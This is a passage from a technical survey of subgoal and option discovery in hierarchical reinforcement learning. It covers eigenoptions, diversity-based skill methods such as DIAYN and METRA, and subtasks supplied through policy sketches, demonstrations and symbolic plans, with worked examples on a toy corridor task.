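In the seven-state graph, the second eigenvector is 0 at the door and has opposite signs in the two rooms. If its value is 1 at the far states on the right and *x* at the state beside the door, the equation for a far state is 2 − 1 − *x* = λ, and the equation for the state beside the door is 3*x* − 2 = λ*x*. Together they give λ² − 4λ + 1 = 0. The smaller solution is λ = 2 − √3, or about 0.27, so *x* is about 0.73. The table also includes the third eigenvector, which has an eigenvalue of about 1.59. Both eigenvectors are scaled so that the largest entry is 1.

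| State | Betweenness | Second eigenvector | Third eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far states, left | 0 | −1 | −0.35 |
| Beside the door, left | 8 | −0.73 | 0.21 |
| Door | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Beside the door, right | 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Far states, right | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |

Machado and colleagues turn each eigenvector into an intrinsic reward, which they call an eigenpurpose:

$$r(s,s')=e[s']-e[s]$$

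An eigenoption is the best policy for this reward. The agent has an extra action, terminate, with a value of 0, so the option stops in any state where no ordinary action has a positive value. Machado and colleagues prove that every eigenoption stops in at least one state if the discount is below 1 and the number of states is finite. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so each one yields two options that run in opposite directions.

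Starting from a far state on the left, the second eigenvector's option receives rewards of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27 on its way to a far state on the right. It stops there because moving to the other far state gives no reward and moving back towards the door gives −0.27. The option receives its largest rewards entering and leaving the door, where the eigenvector's values rise fastest, but it does not stop at the door because the values keep rising beyond it. The experiments by Machado and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which raises the value beside the door from 0.73 to 0.93 and leaves the endpoint the same.

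The third eigenvector peaks at the door, so one of its two options goes there, but that option comes after both options from the second eigenvector. Machado and colleagues found the same in the four rooms, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway entrance.

Betweenness and eigenoptions produce different subgoals from the same graph. In an environment with two rooms, betweenness selects the door between them, while eigenoptions lead to far corners. Both subgoals have a precise basis in the environment's structure, but only the door is a step that a person would name when describing how to get from one room to the other.

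### Why eigenoptions avoid doorways

Machado and colleagues consider it an advantage that not all of their options lead to bottlenecks. They measured diffusion time, the average number of steps needed to get from one random state to another when choosing randomly among single actions and options. In the four rooms, adding options that led only to doorways made diffusion time longer than it was with single actions alone. An agent that keeps returning to doorways rarely takes enough single actions in a row to reach the corners.

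The first few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, but a larger set improved it greatly, because different eigenoptions run for different lengths of time and lead to different places. In a second test, an agent had to learn to reach the opposite corner of an open grid, an I-shaped maze and the four rooms. Over 100 trials, it did best with 64 eigenoptions. In further tests in the four rooms, with varied starts and goals, eigenoptions beat doorway options when the goal was far from the doorways. Doorway options were more competitive when the goal was close to a doorway.

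This is consistent with the result of Solway and colleagues, because their simulated agent learned which doorway option to use instead of continuing to choose at random. Machado and colleagues note that in planning, an option is a shortcut that the agent can ignore, but in random exploration, every extra option changes where the agent spends its time. The subgoals that people prefer suit planning, and an agent exploring at random may need less intuitive ones.

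### From graphs to screens

Atari games have too many states to list, so Machado and colleagues recorded the change in the game's 1,024 bits of memory at each step, collected 25,000 such changes in a matrix and computed its singular vectors. They prove that for a small environment, with every transition sampled once, this gives the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian.

The researchers inspected all 1,024 options for each game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, some options headed for a particular lane, and one scored 28 points without using the reward, close to the scores of the best algorithms of the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, some went to staircases, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals that designers had specified by hand for h-DQN. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Some options had subgoals that could be named, but a person had to look through all 1,024 to find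 them. The options also chose actions by looking one step ahead in the game's emulator, so they had not yet learned policies of their own.

A second route uses the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993. For each pair of states, it records how often the agent can expect to visit the second after starting in the first, with later visits discounted. If P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, the whole table is

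$$\Psi=I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$$

An eigenvector of the transition matrix P with eigenvalue *p* is also an eigenvector of the successor representation Ψ, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γ*p*). For an agent that moves at random, I − P is another normalised version of the Laplacian, so Ψ has the same eigenvectors as that Laplacian. In the seven-state graph, the relevant eigenvector is 0 at the door, ±0.76 beside it and ±1 at the far states, and its eigenoption again leads the agent to a far state.

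An agent can learn Ψ with the same kind of step-by-step update it uses for values, without building the graph. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) used this equivalence to remove the need for a known linear description of the states, and tested the method on Atari games with a representation learned from raw pixels. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) built a general framework for discovering options on the same idea, and points out that the successor representation also lets an agent combine existing options without further learning. These methods don't make the options easier to name. Since Ψ depends on the agent's policy, the subgoals also partly reflect how the agent happened to move while learning.

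### The objection that eigenoptions are hard to interpret

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) write in *SDRL* that the options in Machado's approach are difficult to interpret, and they propose subtasks that human experts define in symbols. They make this remark in a review of earlier work and don't test it. Machado and colleagues, however, describe several of their options as meaningful, such as walking down a corridor or going to the corner of an open room.

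The first few eigenoptions in a simple grid are easy to describe once you have watched them. But the agent performed best with 64, and later eigenvectors rise and fall many times across the map, which makes their options harder to describe. Symmetry can also make the description arbitrary. In an empty square room, one eigenvector rises from left to right and another rises from bottom to top, and both have the same eigenvalue. Any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector, so the same room can produce an option that goes to the right-hand wall or one that goes to the top right corner, depending on which mixture the software returns.

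Faithfulness is easier to test for an eigenoption than for an option from option-critic, even when correspondence is poor. An eigenoption's reward is fixed before training and does not depend on the task, so an experimenter can start the option from any state and check whether it moves toward higher values of its eigenvector and stops at a local maximum.

Interpretability has not been the main criterion for these methods. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues summarise each family of discovery methods in a table with columns for credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but not interpretability. They describe better exploration as the main benefit of methods based on eigenvectors, and acknowledge that researchers still don't know what counts as good structure.

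### An incomplete graph and an unknown task

All these methods depend on how much of the graph the agent has seen. Before the corridor agent first picks up the key, it knows only the chain of six states in which it doesn't have the key. Betweenness picks cells 2 and 3 because they are in the middle. Cell 3 happens to contain the key, but cell 2 is empty.

Şimşek and Barto tested a partial remedy. Their agent wandered at random for 40,000 steps and built a new graph from every 1,000. A state became a subgoal if it had appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a local peak in at least 20% of them. They tested the method on a grid of six rooms and on an open grid where the penalty for crossing some squares was 100 times larger than for others. The high-penalty squares left two gaps that served as doorways, although the agent could still cross anywhere. Graph cuts cannot find such gaps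 because every square is still connected to its neighbours, and two earlier algorithms by Şimşek and her colleagues found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial there. The new method still relied on random wandering, which rarely gets an agent past a locked door.

An agent that knows the whole graph but not the reward cannot tell which bottlenecks matter. If the corridor had an empty side room, the room's entrance would also be a bottleneck, though an irrelevant one. A designer using betweenness can correct this by giving more weight to journeys that the task rewards, but too much weight removes the subgoals altogether. If only the journey from cell 0 to cell 8 counts, all nine states between them get the same score, and neither the key nor the door stands out.

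## Skills rewarded for being distinguishable

Graph methods find subgoals first and then train an option to reach each one. A designer can instead train a fixed number of options together, without a graph or a task reward, and reward each one for behaving differently from the others. Researchers call these options skills. A skill has no stopping rule of its own and usually runs for a whole episode or a fixed number of steps. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, one of the best-known methods for learning skills.

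### How DIAYN trains skills

At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a label *z* at random from a fixed list, and the policy π(a|s,z) acts with that label until the episode ends. A second network, the classifier, estimates the label from the states the agent visits. The method maximises the mutual information between states and labels, which measures how much a state reveals about the label:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

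H(Z) is the entropy of the labels, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the state is known. DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible, so its full objective is

$$F=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

Calculating p(z|s) exactly would mean summing over all states and skills, so DIAYN uses the classifier's estimate q(z|s) instead. On average, log q(z|s) cannot exceed log p(z|s), because the gap between the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. This gives a lower bound that the agent can maximise:

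$$F\ge H(A\mid S,Z)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

Suppose there are four labels and DIAYN has drawn label 2. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy picks an action for the current state and label 2, and the agent moves to a new state.
2. The classifier estimates the probability of label 2 in that state. The agent's reward is log q − log p, so an estimate of 0.6 pays log(0.6/0.25) = 0.88. An estimate of 0.25, which is no better than chance, pays 0, and an estimate of 0.1 pays −0.92.
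3. A standard learning algorithm changes the policy to earn more of this reward, plus a bonus for random actions with a weight of 0.1.
4. The classifier's parameters change so that it gives label 2 a higher probability in that state.

At first the classifier does no better than chance, but any accidental difference between two skills makes it slightly more accurate, and the reward then trains the skills to increase that difference.

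DIAYN draws all labels equally often throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, instead learned how often to draw each label. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged "cheetah", it soon drew only a handful of skills, because the more diverse skills were drawn more often and so received more training. In option-critic, an option that improves early is likewise chosen more often and trained more.

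Without any task reward, the cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. The researchers then trained a new manager policy whose actions were skill labels. It chose a skill every 10 steps to get the cheetah over hurdles and every 100 steps to take the ant through five waypoints, and did better on both tasks than several methods without a hierarchy. The designer sets how long each skill lasts, rather than the agent discovering it.

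### What the objective leaves open

The reward discourages duplicate skills. If all four skills visit the same states equally often, the best possible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.25 and the agent receives no reward. The reward also encourages a limited form of faithfulness, because an agent given a label has to reach states from which an observer could infer that label. But as with the commands in feudal reinforcement learning, a label means only the behaviour it came to produce.

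The skills' labels are arbitrary, as in the earlier relabelling argument, because the classifier can swap its outputs whenever two skills swap labels. The objective does not determine how to divide the states either. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the best pairs of skills for a square grid, leaving out the bonus for random actions. The two skills can split the grid into top and bottom halves or into left and right halves. Both splits reach the maximum of log 2, because the classifier can identify the label with certainty from any state.

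With the bonus, how the skills divide the environment matters slightly more. A skill that moves at random must avoid crossing into the other skill's territory, which restricts its actions along the border. Shorter borders therefore earn more reward, and in two rooms joined by a doorway, the shortest border is at the doorway. DIAYN's objective thus somewhat favors dividing the environment where a person would, but this effect is small compared with the reward for being distinguishable.

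In the corridor, that reward can even favour skills that nobody would find useful. Suppose each episode lasts ten steps and there are three labels. In one set of skills, the first fetches the key and waits, the second opens the door and waits, and the third walks to the goal. These skills share their early states, so even the best classifier often cannot tell them apart, and their average reward is 3.9 per episode. In a second set, the skills wait in cell 0, cell 1 and cell 2, and their average reward is 9.9 out of a maximum of 11.0. The bonus for random actions could add at most 1.1 to either figure, so the second set would still score higher.

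Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this risk, noting that a slight difference in states can distinguish two skills that are not meaningfully different. They hoped that random actions would push the skills apart. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works on the ant in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, using pairs of continuous numbers as labels. DIAYN's skills held various postures without going anywhere, since the classifier could identify the label from the joint angles. Most of the other methods they tested also failed to produce skills that travelled, even with five numbers per label. The ant in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments did learn to walk, but it had a finite list of labels, which may explain part of the difference.

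Park and colleagues explain the result by noting that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states or labels. Stretching a tiny movement into a long walk does not raise the score, so training settles on whichever solution is easiest to learn.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving the classifier only part of the state. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it the ant's centre of mass, so the skills had to differ in where the ant went. This improved the ant's performance on the waypoint task. The designer then decides which differences count, and the agent has no reason to learn skills that differ in other ways.

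### Diversity bonuses for options

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic*, added a diversity bonus to option-critic, so that the agent learned from the task at the same time. Their bonus depends on how much the options' action probabilities differ in the current state, instead of on which states they lead to:

$$R_{aug}=(1-\tau)\,R+\tau\,R_{bonus}$$

Here τ sets the weight of the bonus relative to R, the task reward. Kamat and Precup based the bonus on actions rather than states because an option for leaping over hurdles should be useful wherever there is a hurdle, and because an agent's representation of states may still be poor early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues had rejected using actions because an observer cannot see an action that changes nothing, and that objection also applies here. In cell 0 of the corridor, one option could press left and another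 could press use, and both would earn the bonus without moving.

They also replaced option-critic's termination rule. In each state, the agent subtracts the bonus's recent average from its current value and divides the result by the standard deviation. An option becomes more likely to stop where this score is positive and more likely to continue where it is negative. Because the scores average zero, both effects occur, which removes the steady drift towards one-step options.

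In simulated robot tasks with two options, over 20 runs each, ordinary option-critic came to rely on one option, while the new method kept using both. The new method learned more slowly at first but usually finished with higher scores. In the four-rooms task, averaged over 300 runs, it learned the first goal about as fast as option-critic and recovered almost 70 steps faster when the goal moved. Both methods tended to stop their options near the hallways, so those stops are not evidence for the new rule.

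The example that was easiest to interpret came from a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar. The options stopped in the stem, before the agent had chosen a side, and a single option then took it to the chosen goal. In another task, one option turned the agent on the spot until the goal came into view, and the other moved it towards the goal. A person might well describe the tasks this way, but Kamat and Precup illustrate these behaviours with sample runs and do not report how often such a division appeared.

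Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via Infomax Options*, applied mutual information to where options end. Their InfoMax Option Critic builds on the termination critic, which rewards each option for ending in predictable places. It also rewards different options for ending in different places when they start from the same state:

$$I(X_f;O\mid X_s)=H(X_f\mid X_s)-H(X_f\mid X_s,O)$$

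X_s is the state where an option starts, X_f is the state where it ends, and O is the option. A classifier estimates which option was running from those two states. The termination probability at a state *x* along the way then changes in proportion to

$$\log p(o\mid x_s,x)-\log p(o\mid x_s,x_f)$$

An option might be identified with probability 0.9 if it stopped at *x*, but with only probability 0.5 from where it actually stopped. The difference in natural log probability is 0.59, so the option becomes more likely to stop at *x*.

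This objective does not guarantee long options. From the middle of an open room, four options that each move one cell in a different direction already reach the maximum of log 4. Kanagawa and Kaneko considered a version that discourages such options by averaging over starting states, as the termination critic does, but chose the one above because it is easier to optimise.

In a four-room grid with two nearby goals worth 1 point and a distant one worth 2, the method found the distant goal in most of ten trials, while an agent without options always settled for a nearby one. The method's four options ended in mostly separate regions, whereas option-critic's regions overlapped and one of its options had no ending region. The maps of these regions show the best model from several trials, so they do not indicate how typical the result is.

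In a billiards task where the goals moved periodically, the method performed as well as a version of option-critic that had the same improvements except for the new termination rule, so the other improvements account for its success there. Kanagawa and Kaneko also tried to compare against the termination critic, but could not reliably reproduce its published results.

### Rewarding distance

To stop skills from differing only in posture, Park and colleagues kept the labels but dropped mutual information. Their method, LSD, learns a function φ that maps each state to a point in the same space as the labels, and rewards the agent for moving in the direction that its label gives:

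$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

Without a constraint, φ, which maps states to the learned space, could magnify every movement and make the reward arbitrarily large. LSD therefore requires two states to be no farther apart in the learned space than in the original state space. The agent has to change its state more to get more reward, so small changes in posture produce little.

Over eight runs, LSD's ant travelled far from its starting point in almost every direction. With 16 separate labels, it learned five skills for moving around, six for rotating, three for posing and two for flipping, and a person could name each group. The method still needs a meaningful measure of distance between states, which camera images do not provide.

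Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced this measure with temporal distance, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. They start from a version of mutual information that uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two distributions lie, and simplify it to the same reward as LSD's. The constraint becomes

$$\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert\le 1\quad\text{for every pair of neighbouring states}$$

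Training alternates between updating φ and updating the policy. Because each label has only two numbers, φ keeps the features that take longest to change, such as the ant's position, and drops short-lived ones, such as the pose of each leg.

This changes the subgoals in the corridor. Suppose φ gives a single number, the labels are +1 and −1, and episodes last ten steps. Waiting in any cell now earns no reward. In the best solution, φ rises by 1 at each of the ten steps to the goal, so the +1 skill earns 10 for completing the whole task and the −1 skill stays at the start. Neither skill stops at the key or the door. As with the first eigenoptions, the reward leads the agent through the bottlenecks to the far end of the environment.

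The researchers tested METRA against 11 earlier methods in five robot environments, with eight runs each for most comparisons. Only METRA learned to move around in two environments where the four-legged robot and the humanoid received only camera images, though the researchers coloured the floor so that the images revealed the robot's position. A manager trained on top of the frozen skills achieved the best or nearly the best results in all five tasks.

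METRA also lets an experimenter request a skill by its outcome. To reach a state *g*, the experimenter computes φ(g) − φ(s), scales it to length 1 and uses it as the label. METRA reached chosen goals better this way than a method built for that purpose, which is direct evidence of faithfulness because the experimenter chose the outcome in advance. Only features that φ keeps can be requested, so if φ records only an ant's position, the experimenter cannot request a particular pose. Park and colleagues note that the learned distance is the same in both directions, which suits environments where most moves can be reversed but may be too restrictive elsewhere.

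### Adding people's categories

Distance measures how different two skills are, but not which differences matter to a person. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) addresses part of this problem by training skills to change particular variables with as few side effects as possible. Such skills are easier to name, since "move the cup" poorly describes a skill that also knocks over the bottle, but the designer still has to supply meaningful variables.

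*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) instead uses language to measure how much states differ. A language model describes each state, a second model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the agent learns skills that move it as far as possible in the space of those vectors. Two postures with the same description would count as the same, even if their joint angles differed.

People can also guide the agent during training. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) combines the usual reward for diversity with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Its skills can suit people's preferences and still be mostly of one kind, such as many ways of running forwards. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana therefore ask a person to sort short clips into categories, such as running or jumping, or to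 mark them as irrelevant. They prove that as the number of categories grows, a comparison becomes less likely to be informative about a relevant category, but a label does not.

A classifier learns from the labels, and part of each skill's *z* now specifies one of the person's categories. The agent's reward is the log of the probability that the classifier gives to that category, so a probability of 0.8 for "running" gives a reward of −0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30. DIAYN's classifier learns to recognise whatever the skills do, but here the agent has to learn skills that fit the person's categories. Each category therefore has a name before the agent learns the matching skills, though the rest of *z*, which distinguishes, for example, different ways of running, is still arbitrary.

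Hussonnois and colleagues compared skills trained on labels with skills trained on preferences in a circular room, where the desired behaviours were trips to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different sectors. Skills trained on labels covered the sectors fairly evenly, while those trained on preferences covered them noticeably less well when there were four or more. The method using labels also tended to outperform earlier methods in four robot environments. However, the label categories there were the same tasks later used for testing, information that methods without human feedback did not have.

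A program simulated the person's labels in nearly all of these experiments. In the one trial with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for the room with four sectors, and the resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels. The real and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, even though the categories were only regions of a room.

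## Subtasks supplied by sketches and demonstrations

Hussonnois and colleagues asked people to sort behaviours into categories, which do not indicate when a behaviour should occur in a task. A policy sketch gives the order of subtasks by listing their names, such as "get wood, use toolshed" for making a plank, without explaining how to do them. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, trained agents with these sketches and the tasks' own rewards, but gave them no intrinsic reward and no signal when they completed a subtask.

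### How an agent learns from a sketch

Each name has its own sub-policy, a small neural network that receives the state of the environment as input but not the task. The sub-policy can take any ordinary action or a special stop action, which passes control to the sub-policy for the next name on the list, so the sketch takes the place of the manager.

All the sub-policies learn from the tasks' rewards. The parameters of the sub-policy for name *b* change in proportion to

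$$\sum \nabla\log\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\big(q-c_\tau(s)\big)$$

The sum covers every step that the agent took under that name, in any task. *q* is the return from that step on, and c_τ(s) is a critic's estimate of that return in task τ. Each task needs its own critic because the same state can have different values in different tasks. For example, an agent holding wood has nearly finished a plank but is still far from a gem, which also requires an axe.

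Training starts with the tasks that have the shortest lists. Once the average reward on each of them passes 0.8 out of 1, the agent also gets tasks whose lists are one name longer. The agent practises each task in the current set with probability proportional to 1 minus the task's average reward, so a task at 0.5 comes up five times as often as one at 0.9.

### How a name gets its meaning

The agent is not given the meanings of the English words, so it would have learned in the same way if a random string had replaced "get wood" in every list. The name gets its meaning from the lists in which it appears. "Get wood" comes before "use toolshed" in the list for planks and before "use workbench" in the list for sticks. Its sub-policy has no information about which task it is in, so it cannot set off for either place and has to do something that helps with both. "Use toolshed" also follows "get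 grass" in the list for rope, so its sub-policy cannot identify the missing material unless the state shows it. Two sub-policies cannot swap behaviours, because the lists would then run them in the wrong order.

The corridor shows how much this settles. Suppose the lists are *key, door, goal* for reaching cell 8, *key, back* for bringing the key to cell 0, and *key, door, back* for opening the door and returning. With the first list alone, there are 36 ways to divide the ten steps among the three names if each name gets at least one step. With all three lists, 12 remain:

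- *Key* cannot run past step 4, because the agent then turns right in one task and left in another. *Door* cannot run past step 7 for the same reason.
- *Door* cannot stop before step 5. Otherwise *back* would be in force in cell 3 with the key just picked up, where one task needs a move to the left and another a move to the right.
- *Key* can still stop after any of steps 1 to 4, if whichever sub-policy comes next finishes fetching the key.

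A person would stop *key* after step 4 and *door* after step 7. These are the latest stopping points the lists allow, but the reward is the same for the other 11 divisions. The crafting lists are more restrictive because "use toolshed" follows several materials, but "get wood" could still stop in front of a tree, and "use toolshed" could then pick up whatever the agent was facing.

### What the sketch experiments found

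Andreas and colleagues tested sketches in three environments. For the crafting game, a simple grid world inspired by Minecraft, they wrote ten sketches using eight subtask names. In a maze of rooms with locked doors, the subtask names were directions. In the third environment, a simulated four-legged robot had to follow a winding path along a cliff, and the subtask names were compass points. The robot also received small rewards for progress, but in the other two environments the agent was rewarded only at the end.

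The agent with one sub-policy per name did best in all three. The table shows the share of crafting tasks each agent completed. For the last two columns, the researchers left two tasks out of training, then either gave the agent the sketches for those tasks or made it learn which subtasks to use.

| Agent | All ten tasks | New tasks, with sketch | New tasks, without sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-policy per name | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
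| One policy that reads the whole sketch | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| A separate policy for each task | 0.44 | – | 0.01 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |

The agent in the second row received the same lists and still failed on the new tasks. The names alone were therefore not enough, and the gain came from tying each name to a single sub-policy. Andreas and colleagues describe the other agents' reward on the new tasks as negligible, which does not fit option-critic's 0.42.

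Running the sub-policies in a new order also tests faithfulness, but the test is easier than it looks. One of the two new tasks was making an axe, and its list of four names matches the first four names for getting a gem, a task the agent had practised. The other, making a bed, required a new combination, but the table gives only one figure for both tasks. Andreas and colleagues call the sub-policies interpretable, but they measured only whether the agent finished the task, not where each sub-policy stopped.

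They also removed parts of the training procedure. With a critic that gave a single constant estimate, the agent reached less than half the full version's performance after three million episodes. Starting with short lists and practising the weaker tasks more often each made learning faster. The researchers warn that spending too long on easy tasks may teach an agent sub-policies that do not generalise. In the corridor, for example, an agent that had practised only *key, back* could learn to fetch the key during *back*.

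### Recordings without names

A person can demonstrate the task instead of listing its steps, and leave the learner to divide the recording into subtasks. The method in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* needs only the recorded states and actions and the number of options, but Jiang and colleagues found that it proposes many false boundaries.

Training alternates between two calculations. The program first estimates the probability that each option was active at each time step, and the probability that it stopped there. If two options were equally likely beforehand, and one moves right 90% of the time and the other 10%, a recorded move to the right makes the first option 90% likely. The program adjusts this figure using neighbouring steps, because options tend to persist. It then trains each option on all the steps, weighted by these probabilities.

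The most realistic test used recordings of eight surgeons, who each performed three training exercises five times with a surgical robot. Experts had labeled the surgeon's activity in every frame. Exactly one change in these labels fell within a 300-millisecond window around 72% of the learned boundaries, compared with 14% for random guesses. This is good evidence that the method found real structure in human movement, but the 72% figure does not account for label changes that the method missed or show whether the same option came back whenever a surgeon repeated an activity.

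*DDCO* (2017) extended the method to continuous robot movements and tested it on a physical surgical robot, which inserted needles and picked them out of a bin. It chose the number of options automatically by checking which number gave the best predictions on recordings held back from training, so the result may differ from the number a person would choose.

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, used a different way of dividing recordings. Their program predicts where the first segment ends, summarises that segment as one of a fixed set of codes, masks it and repeats the process on the rest. A worker that sees only the current state and the code then has to reproduce the recorded actions. Before training, the designer sets the number of segments and a typical length λ, which gives a segment of *k* steps a prior probability proportional to

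$$e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^{k}}{k!}$$

If λ is 4, the probability is 0.195 for four steps, 0.073 for one step and 0.005 for ten. The prior therefore discourages both one-step segments and a single segment that covers the whole demonstration. As *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) points out, CompILE draws a segment's length once, whereas an option has a probability of stopping at every step.

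Kipf and colleagues trained the program on recordings of a simulated arm touching three coloured targets in turn, then tested it on new recordings with three or five targets. They also trained versions with extra labels. The table shows how accurately each version recovered the exact boundaries.

| Supplied in training | Three targets | Five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of segments only | 62.0% | 41.7% |
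| Also the name of each segment | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Also the boundaries | 99.8% | 98.8% |

Names were almost as useful as boundaries and are much quicker to write down. This comparison is the clearest measurement here of what a vocabulary adds, because the three versions differ only in their labels. A simple method that placed boundaries wherever an action was surprising scored 24.8% with three targets, far below even the version without names.

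The codes could be hard to read even when the boundaries were right. In a grid world where the agent had to pick up particular kinds of object, the unlabelled version reliably found the right boundaries, but its codes mostly recorded where the agent was going, not what kind of object it was picking up. A person would describe a segment as "pick up the key", while its code meant something closer to "go to the top left".

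### One sketch for each recording

Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, combined sketches with demonstrations. Each recorded demonstration comes with a sketch that lists its subtasks in order but doesn't give their times, so the learner has to work out which steps belong to which subtask. A recording of ten steps with three subtasks can be divided in 36 ways, as in the corridor. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm dialled a four-digit number in about 200 steps, which can be divided among the four digits in about 1.3 million ways.

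TACO considers all of these alignments together. Let α_t(l) be the probability of the recorded actions up to step *t*, with the *l*-th name in force at that step. It follows from the previous step:

$$\alpha_t(l)=\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)\Big[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{stop}\mid s_t)+\alpha_{t-1}(l)\,\big(1-\pi_l(\text{stop}\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

One term in the brackets covers the case where the previous name has just stopped, and the other covers the case where the current one has continued. For the dialling task, this takes about 800 small calculations instead of 1.3 million.

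Suppose *key* was active at the last step with α = 0.6, and *door* could not have been active. *Key* stops with probability 0.5. The recorded action is a move to the right, which *key* takes with probability 0.2 and *door* with probability 0.8. *Door* now has α = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and *key* has 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06. Given the steps so far, *door* is four times as likely as *key* to be active, so its sub-policy gets most of the training from this action. That training makes *door* better at predicting such actions, which makes the alignment more certain.

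This feedback can also lock in an early guess too soon, so Shiarlis and colleagues switched off random parts of the networks during training to explore different alignments.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested TACO on a navigation task, the crafting game and two versions of the dialling task, one using only camera images. It labelled at least 95% of time steps with the correct subtask in all four. With enough recordings, its sub-policies performed about as well as sub-policies trained on the true boundaries, and in the dialling task without images they performed better once there were 1,000 recordings. The researchers suggest that training on many possible alignments prevents the sub-policies from overfitting.

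A person writes four digits for each recording instead of marking about 200 steps, which saves a lot of labour. The experiments did not measure the effort of real annotators, though, because programs generated the recordings and the sketches.

### Experts who choose the next subgoal

A sketch and a recording both come before the agent acts. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, instead let an expert respond to what the agent does. In their most successful method, the expert first demonstrates some complete solutions with their subgoals. Each later episode then goes as follows:

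1. The agent's manager chooses subgoals and the worker carries them out.
2. The expert checks whether the whole task succeeded. If it did, the expert gives no further feedback.
3. If it failed, the expert writes down the right subgoal at each point where the manager made a choice.
4. The expert goes through the subgoals in order and checks whether the worker reached each one. If the manager chose correctly but the worker failed, the expert labels the right actions for that subgoal.

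In the method of Le and colleagues, the expert never labels actions for a subgoal that the agent should not have been pursuing. They prove an upper bound on how much feedback this requires compared with labelling whole episodes. Suppose a task has ten subgoals of five steps each, and each label or check counts as one unit. Correcting a failed episode then takes at most 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 units, compared with 50 for labelling every action. In randomly generated mazes of 16 rooms, where the subgoals were the four neighbouring rooms and the target, the agent solved nearly all the test mazes after fewer than 1,000 episodes.

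In a second version, the expert supplies only subgoals and the worker learns to reach them by reinforcement learning. For the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers named four subgoals: the bottom of the right-hand stairs, the key, the stairs again and the door. They wrote the list once and drew a small rectangle on the screen for each landmark. A subgoal counted as reached when at least 30% of the pixels in its rectangle changed. This makes each subgoal easy to name and check, but anything that changed enough of those pixels would count, even if the agent had not reached the landmark.

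### Subgoals written as facts

The subgoal can also be a statement that is true or false. In the corridor, a designer might define the facts "has key" and "door open", and a rule that opening the door makes "door open" true if "has key" is true. A subtask is then a change from one set of facts to another, and a person can read it without watching the agent. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues, who found eigenoptions hard to interpret, call their own system interpretable by construction.

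Their planner works out a sequence of subtasks from the rules, and a worker learns each subtask from an intrinsic reward. A third component measures how reliably the worker succeeds and estimates the long-run reward ρ(s,a) of attempting subtask *a* in situation *s*. The quality of a plan Π is the sum

$$\text{quality}(\Pi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\Pi}\rho(s,a)$$

and the planner then looks for a plan with a higher quality than the last. Untried subtasks start with a very high ρ, which makes the planner try them. If the worker cannot learn a subtask, its estimate falls and the planner can look for another route.

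The designer has to supply the list of facts, the rules for how subtasks change them, and a trained program that decides from the screen which facts are true. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is less work than it sounds, because a rough model is enough and much of it carries over between tasks. Their two test environments, Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge, both involve moving between places and carrying objects. The subtask names are only as reliable as the program that reads the screen. If it mistakes a shadow for the key, the worker earns its reward for reaching the shadow, even though the plan calls the subtask "get key".

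A designer can also write the manager as an automaton, a set of named stages with rules for moving between them. In a family of methods going back to Parr and Russell in 1998, the designer writes the automaton and reinforcement learning fills in the details. A sketch is a simple case, with one stage after another and no branches. Andreas and colleagues built a version for comparison that learned one set of value estimates for every subtask, and it did considerably worse than separate sub-policies. They attribute this to the strong assumptions these methods make about rewards and states.

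### Where supplied subtasks go wrong

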